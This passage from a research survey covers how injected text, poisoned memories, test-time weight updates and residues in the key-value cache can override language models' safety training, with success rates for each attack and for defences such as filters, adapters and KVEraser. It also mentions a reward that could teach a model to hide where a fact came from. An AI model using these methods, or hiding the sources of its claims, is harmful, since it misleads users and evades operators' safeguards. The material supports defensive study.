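Between the last two rows, the rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. These results come from simple questions, and the same language model wrote the facts for training and testing. On false facts from two public collections, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

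The belief rate counts only answers that rely on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, which largely explains why it started low. In a related test, the original model followed the prompted fact in 30% of answers, but only 8% of answers did so without saying where the fact came from. Training therefore made the model follow the prompted facts more often and present them as its own knowledge. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rate of following rose to about 90%, but the belief rate never exceeded 20%.

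Sutradhar and Roger then tested how well the beliefs withstood challenge. The user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer, and a belief counted as held only if the model still asserted it at the end. Prompted facts survived more often than in the original model, but less often than facts that researchers had trained directly into a model. Directly trained facts of all four kinds also held up better when a question assumed the true version.

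The difference is clearest for events after the knowledge cutoff. Direct training implants these events easily because nothing in the model's knowledge contradicts them. The model that learned to accept prompted facts did worse on these events than on other facts, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

Further training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This made the model more resistant to pushback, but not as resistant as direct training did. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such a reward may teach a model to hide the source of a fact without making it believe the fact any more deeply. They also searched a readout of the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", and found almost none for facts between the markers.

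This training would make the payments assistant less secure. An attacker who could write between the markers could insert a false exception to the payee rule, and the model would present it as prior knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for research, not products.

Training facts directly into the weights also had a drawback in their comparison. Models that had learned a single false fact from documents became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model that had learned from thousands of prompted facts kept most of that ability.

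### How much text can bring back a rare behaviour

A trained-in lesson usually makes the unwanted behaviour rare without making it impossible. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed what follows from this under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋):

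P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the small weight of the badly behaved source. Every sentence in the context that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the odds towards P₋. If the n-th sentence is r_n times as likely under P₋, then

odds after n sentences = α / (1 − α) × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

Suppose training has reduced the odds of skipping the phone call to 1 in 10,000, and each sentence the attacker adds is ten times as likely under the unwanted behaviour as under the wanted one.

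| Sentences added | Odds of the unwanted behaviour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Better training that reduces the starting odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million only raises the number of sentences the attacker needs for even odds from four to six. Weakening the evidence makes a larger difference. If each sentence is only twice as likely under the unwanted behaviour, the attacker needs 14 sentences to reach even odds from 1 in 10,000.

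A protective system prompt works the same way in the opposite direction. A sentence that is ten times as likely under the wanted behaviour as under the unwanted one forces the attacker to add one more sentence to offset it, but an attacker who controls the full context can delete the protective sentence.

The result assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture, that the unwanted behaviour has a probability above zero, that each new sentence keeps adding evidence, and that the attacker has enough room in the context. The theorem shows that suitable text exists but not how to find it, and it covers only the model, not the software around it.

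### Many-shot jailbreaking and later evidence

The best-known experimental parallel is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), in which Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a model's context with invented exchanges where an assistant complied with harmful requests. The attack usually failed with a few exchanges but worked on the leading models of the time with up to 256. Its effectiveness followed a power law, so the researchers could predict the effect of adding more exchanges.

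Further safety training raised the number of examples the attack needed but did not change how quickly additional examples helped. In the odds calculation, training lowered α but left the strength of each piece of evidence about the same.

The calculation does not apply literally to real models, which need far more than four sentences. If 256 examples moved the odds from 1 in 10,000 to even, each example would, on average, be about 4% more likely under the unwanted behaviour than otherwise, since 1.037^256 is about 10,000.

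In one test, a defence that checked and modified the prompt before the model read it cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, but an attacker who controls the full context could bypass it.

Later work suggests that a long context can weaken safety training even without harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that context length mattered more than content, and that repeated or meaningless text could also make an attack succeed. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found less regular effects in agents. As the context grew, some models refused more and others refused less. The mixture model predicts neither result, because meaningless text should favour neither source.

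### Safety behaviour that acts on every token

The adapters tested in *Constitutional adapters* kept their effect in long contexts where safety instructions lost theirs. These trained components are small enough to add to a finished model or remove from it. One version consists of extra weights. The other changes the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while reading, by an amount that depends on what the model is processing.

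The researchers trained one component on about 18,000 synthetic documents that showed an AI system following the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. These documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. The researchers trained a second component on similar documents about careful work that did not mention values. Subtracting the second component from the first removed the effects of writing style and left mainly the effects of the principles.

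A long-context test placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the safety instructions and a jailbreak. With no defence, the small model Qwen3.5-4B resisted 45% of the attacks without the book and 36% with the longest extract. At long lengths, the model resisted fewer attacks with safety instructions in the prompt than without them.

The next table covers attacks that change in response to the model's answers. PAIR rewrites a single request after each failure, while Crescendo and ActorAttack work towards the harmful goal over a conversation. The figures are attack success rates, and the adapters' rates are averaged over three training runs.

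| Attack | No defence | Safety instructions | Adapter in added weights | Adapter in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44% | 26% | 3% | 14% |
| Crescendo | 99% | 96% | 75% | 84% |
| ActorAttack | 95% | 90% | 59% | 51% |

The adapters were far better than instructions against all three, but most of the attacks that used a conversation still succeeded. Results varied between training runs. The activation version reduced Crescendo's success rate by 28 percentage points in one run and by only 4 in another. The adapters also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made it worse at coding and using tools.

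An operator can raise an adapter's strength for a suspicious session and lower it again later, which ordinary training does not allow. An attacker who controls only the context cannot remove the adapter or lower its strength. The tests did not include an attacker who knew the adapter's contents and searched for text to defeat it. The largest models tested had only about 8 billion parameters.

### Prompt defences and fine-tuning against fake memories

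Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared prompt-based and trained-in defences against poisoned memories in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. They studied agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency, where mistakes are costly because completed payments are irreversible. They showed that a false record in the history of an agent built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework, could later make the agent send funds to an attacker.

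They then built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks, such as transfers and trades, and more than 500 attack cases. Models were much more vulnerable to false memories than to malicious instructions in the current input.

Prompt-injection defences, including detectors, gave only limited protection once the stored history was corrupt. Fine-tuning substantially reduced the attacks' success and preserved performance on single-step tasks. This agrees with the results for false facts and adapters. An attacker's text can weaken the effect of other text in the context, but a trained-in habit is present whatever the attacker writes.

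However, the benchmark's attacks were fixed, so the comparison does not show how the fine-tuned model would cope with an attacker who adapted to it. Side effects on longer tasks also matter, because an agent relies more on its record of earlier steps in those tasks. An agent that has learned to distrust payment details in its history might reject a genuine address that the user saved the week before.

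## Models that keep learning while they read

The lessons discussed so far were all trained in before the attacker sent anything. In test-time learning, a model learns from the text it reads by updating some of its weights during use. Researchers have used this to improve performance on specialist subjects, long documents and difficult reasoning. It also lets an attacker who can only send messages change the weights.

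### How a message becomes a weight update

In one version for chat services, the service leaves the original weights θ alone and adds a small set of extra weights φ, called an adapter. Each conversation starts with φ_0 = 0, so the adapter has no effect at first. When message q_t arrives, the model answers it using the conversation so far, C_t, and the current adapter:

r_t ~ p_{θ,φ_{t−1}}(· | C_t, q_t)

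A learning step L then adjusts the adapter so that the model would have predicted the words of that message better:

φ_t = L(φ_{t−1}, q_t)

The service keeps φ_t for the next turn and discards it when the conversation ends. The update does not use the model's own replies, and nothing checks whether the message was true.

What the model read earlier now affects its answer through φ as well as through the context. If an employee explains the payee rule and an attacker then deletes the message, some of its effect remains in the adapter. This might help protect the rule, but a model that has learned to predict a sentence about phone calls may still not insist on a call. The attacker's messages also change the adapter, just as the employee's do.

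### The same messages with and without learning

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters. The attacker is an ordinary user who knows that the service learns during a conversation but not how.

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers prepared 12 messages in advance and sent them to two copies of the model. The last message was the harmful request itself. One copy updated its adapter after each of the first 11 messages, and the other never updated. A judge model scored the final answers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with a single answer and how often it succeeded at least once in ten further answers.

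| Model | One answer, without → with learning | Ten tries, without → with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

On average, learning raised attack success by 13.00 percentage points for one answer and by 22.25 points for ten tries. Over ten tries, the largest increases were in Llama and Gemma, the two models that resisted attacks best without learning.

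The successes were concentrated on certain requests. With learning, Gemma complied in 22% of individual tries. If every request had the same chance of success, at least one of ten tries would have succeeded for about 92% of requests, but the actual figure was 43%.

The two copies also had different conversation histories, because each wrote its own replies. Once a model starts to comply, its compliant replies stay in its context and can influence the final answer. To separate this effect from the effect of the weights, Feng and colleagues combined each history from Qwen3-8B with each set of weights. Each cell gives attack success for one answer and for ten tries.

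| Conversation history | Original weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the copy that did not learn | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the copy that learned | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

With all history removed, the attack succeeded within ten tries on 5% of requests against the original weights and 35% against the adapted ones. Clearing the conversation did not remove the attacker's influence, so a service would also have to reset the adapter.

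When the history was present, much of the effect over ten tries came through the model's earlier replies. Success rose from 67% to 71% when only the weights were changed, and from 67% to 80% when only the history was changed. The adapter had altered those earlier replies, which then worked much like forged ones. Each figure covers only 100 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

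### What the model has to learn from

Further training of almost any kind might weaken a model's safety behaviour, so Feng and colleagues also ran tests in which the models still received and answered the attack messages but updated on different text. These are the averages for ten tries across the four models.

| Text used for learning | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| The attack messages | 66% |
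| Harmless text on the same topic | 44% |
| Harmful text on another topic | 48% |
| Harmless text on unrelated topics | 44% |

Results for individual models differed from the rate without learning by up to 11 points, but no replacement had a consistent effect. The large increase required text that was both harmful and about the same subject as the final request. Shuffling the first 11 messages weakened the attack with and without learning, but learning still increased its success on every model.

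The effect was also mostly specific to one request. Without any history, the adapted Qwen3-8B complied with the final request of its own conversation in 8% of cases and with requests from the other conversations in 2.1%, compared with 1% for the original model. An attacker who used a conversation to weaken the payee rule would probably not weaken the assistant's other rules much.

This attack cannot reach other users because the service discards the adapter after each conversation. A service that shared one adapter among all users would lose that protection, but Feng and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test documents, although the model would learn from a supplier's text too if an employee pasted it into a message. They fixed the messages in advance, so an attacker who responded to each answer might do better.

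### Learning from a single request

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studies models that adapt to one request, answer it and then return to their original weights. It compares services that give the attacker different amounts of control over the text the model learns from. The table shows average success in ten tries with a small adapter.

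| What the model learns from | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| The harmful request itself | 17% |
| Training examples from the attacker | 95% |
| The opening of an answer, written by the attacker | 93% |

The increase from 4% to 17% is less reliable than the others because it depended on the amount of training. Qwen3-8B complied with 16% of requests after one training step but 2% after five. The larger models hardly changed when they learned from the request alone. Llama 3 70B never exceeded 8%, and Qwen3-32B stayed at 2% or below. But when the attacker supplied examples or the start of an answer, both models complied with 78% to 96% of requests.

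Size therefore seems to protect a model that learns only from requests, but not one that learns from answers the attacker has written. Feng and colleagues' attacker supplies only messages, but sends eleven of them. They tested no large models, so it is unknown whether one would resist that attack.

Learning from so little text can also make a model produce nonsense that starts like a compliant answer. Antonelli and colleagues added 50 such outputs to a set of 300 answers used to test judge models. The judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the answer was also meaningful. Feng and colleagues' judge gave irrelevant answers its lowest score, which should reduce the same error.

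As of May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues knew of no commercial API dedicated to test-time learning, so they used a general fine-tuning service. GPT-OSS-120B never complied after training on the request alone, but it complied with 98% to 100% of requests after ten training steps on the attacker's text.

### Why screening messages worked and watching the weights did not

Feng and colleagues tested two defences. The first was a filter, Qwen3Guard, which checked each message separately. It flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages. The model would already have learned from several earlier messages by then, so the service should also discard the adapter when it ends the conversation.

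The filter worked because this attack needs the model to learn from openly harmful text. Two other published attacks, which avoid such text until the last message, gained no consistent advantage from the model's learning. But Feng and colleagues did not report how often the filter stopped harmless conversations, and the attacker did not try to evade it.

The second defence came from Antonelli and colleagues. It checks whether an update has made harmful answers more likely in general, using 100 harmful requests that each have the start of a compliant answer. For each pair, it measures how far the model's perplexity has fallen. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The detector then computes

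d = average fall / standard deviation of the falls

and flags the update if d is above a threshold. In the original tests, where the attacker supplied training examples, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates.

The same detector flagged none of the 100 conversations in Feng and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B, although the attack succeeded in 73 of them. It probably missed these because the adapter mainly affects one request. If perplexity fell by one unit on a single pair and stayed the same on the other 99, the average fall would be 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1, so d would be 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.77.

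Checking every update separately did not help either. With the original threshold, the detector flagged 80% of the attack conversations and 81% of 400 harmless ones. Antonelli and colleagues had warned that an attacker who knew about the detector could probably evade it, but this attack evaded it without being designed to.

### Deleted text can leave a trace in the cache

Deleted text can also keep influencing a model without any change to the model's weights. As the model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token, and it uses them when processing later tokens. Software saves these numbers in a key-value cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

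Suppose a conversation consists of an opening p, a malicious passage e and some later text s. The model computed its results for s after reading e. If the software deletes the passage and its saved results, the cache contains

K(p) and K(s | p, e)

whereas a model that had never seen the passage would have

K(p) and K(s | p)

In the payments example, e could be a forged exception and s an honest invoice. The software can delete every word of the forgery and still keep results that the model computed for the invoice while the forgery was in its context.

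These results can hold quite specific information. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning and continue without the original block, while keeping the cached results for the summary. The researchers then hid a random five-digit number in a block and trained a small classifier to read it from the cache. The classifier identified 65% of the digits in an 8-billion-parameter model and 71% in a 32-billion-parameter one from the cached results for that block's summary, which did not mention the number. Guessing would give 10%. The classifier still identified 27% and 23% of the digits, respectively, from the cached results for the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was removed.

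### Images that still work after removal

*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. The attacker alters a photograph too slightly to notice. A user asks where it was taken, gets a normal answer and moves on to other subjects. The software then hides the photograph from the model but keeps the cached results for the rest of the conversation, and the user asks which stock to buy.

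An earlier version of the attack, designed for images that stay in the context, never worked once the image was hidden. The researchers then optimised the images to keep working after removal. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the attacker's recommendation in about 80% to 90% of conversations when it was for a stock or a political party, and in 40% to 60% when it was for a car or a phone. The researchers used different kinds of photograph for these two pairs of topics, so the difference may come from the images or from the recommendations. The attack also worked when the model could see the image only during the first exchange.

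Dobre and colleagues tested whether the hidden image worked by changing the wording of the model's earlier replies. They kept the conversation's text fixed and recomputed the cache with either the altered or the original image. They used only cases where the full attack had succeeded, and always hid the image just before the final question. The last two columns group the images by the removal point they were optimised to survive.

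| Conversation text written with | Cache computed with | Success, image optimised for removal just before the final question | Success, image optimised for removal after the first exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Original image | 0% | 0% |
| Original image | Altered image | 57% | 92% |
| Original image | Original image | 0% | 0% |

The attack often worked with a contaminated cache and clean text, in which case someone who read the whole conversation would find nothing to remove. It never worked with a clean cache, whatever the text.

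The effect faded as more text followed the image. For the phone recommendation, success fell to about 20% in the longest conversations of the main test. An attacker can slow this fading by optimising images for longer conversations. Taking the best of three attempts for each image, those optimised with up to 12 intervening exchanges still worked after 100 exchanges in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for those optimised with up to six. Averaged over all attempts, the rates were 42% and 23%.

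Summarising the conversation did not remove the effect when the software kept the cached results for the summary. The attack succeeded in 89% of conversations if the image was visible until the model had written the summary, and in 70% if it was visible only during the first exchange. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the summary mentioned the attacker's recommendation. These rates are for the best of three images in each condition, but using the same image for all conditions lowered them only to 85% and 68%.

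On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, the attack succeeded in 73% of conversations after six exchanges. The attacker needed full access to the model's weights to prepare the images, and Dobre and colleagues did not test whether images made for one model work on another. A company that uses an open-weight model is therefore more exposed than one that uses a closed model.

### What it costs to remove the trace

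Recomputing the cache from the remaining text removes a deleted passage's influence completely, but it takes time because the model has to reprocess everything after the passage, even if the passage was short. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the total time to recompute the cache and generate the answer grew 17.6-fold as the context grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Recomputing can also make answers worse. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the same summaries but recomputed their cached results without the original reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. That reasoning was the model's own useful work. In a conversation with an attacker, the cache may hold both useful information and the attacker's influence, and recomputing removes both.

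Li and colleagues trained a small component, KVEraser, to remove a deleted passage's influence with less computation. It replaces the passage's cached results with new ones that counteract its effect on the later text. Its running time rose by only 29.6% between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens.

They tested it on 100 tasks in which a malicious file had made Qwen3-8B choose the wrong software tool. The table shows how many tasks still went wrong after each attempt to remove the file's influence.

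| Method | Wrong tool | Attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file's cached results | 72 | 53 |
| Recompute the first 15% of the text after the file | 58 | 44 |
| Tell the model to ignore the file | 38 | 38 |
| KVEraser | 14 | 14 |

Full recomputation gave better results than KVEraser but took 10.7 times as long.

More than half of these malicious files still worked after deletion, even though nobody had optimised them to survive it. But the unoptimised image attack stopped working as soon as the image was hidden. This difference may have arisen because the list of tools came after the malicious file, so the model read the name of the attacker's tool while the instruction to choose it was still in view.

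Some of the errors may reflect a damaged cache rather than the attacker's influence. In a simpler test, a model had to report one of two numbers after the software deleted the other. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly at most 3% of the time when the software deleted only the cached results, and 100% of the time after full recomputation. Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's errors on the same task and found that many answers included numbers that were neither of the two.

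KVEraser also works only if the passage to remove has already been identified. The researchers tested it on only one passage at a time, and not against an attacker who had prepared for it.

### Cached results shared between users

Some systems save money by sharing cached results between users. They usually reuse results only if all the text up to that point is identical, but newer designs reuse the results for a passage even when the text before it differs.

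In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer design. The attacker submits their own text followed by a common document, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The system saves the results that the model computed for the document after reading the attacker's text. When another user submits the same document, the system reuses those results, even though the attacker's text isn't in that user's context. A single attempt succeeded 94% of the time on average, and the attack remained effective when the system recomputed half of the reused results.

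*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack that needs only a chat interface. The attack targets a system that saves earlier answers, along with their cached results, to help with later questions. The attacker gets the model to produce misleading reasoning and then a harmless-looking answer. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the answer and its cached results. The attack succeeded in up to 79% of cases when the attacker knew the later question exactly, and in 16% to 46% in a more realistic system that reused the results for related questions. A standard prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the saved answers. But those answers still contained the attacker's false conclusion, so the cached results may not account for the whole effect.

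Checking the hash of a reused document would not stop the attack on shared documents, because the document is genuine and unchanged. The system would have to hash the document together with everything before it, and reuse the results only when that hash matches. That would restore the protection of the older design but lose most of the savings that led developers to replace it.
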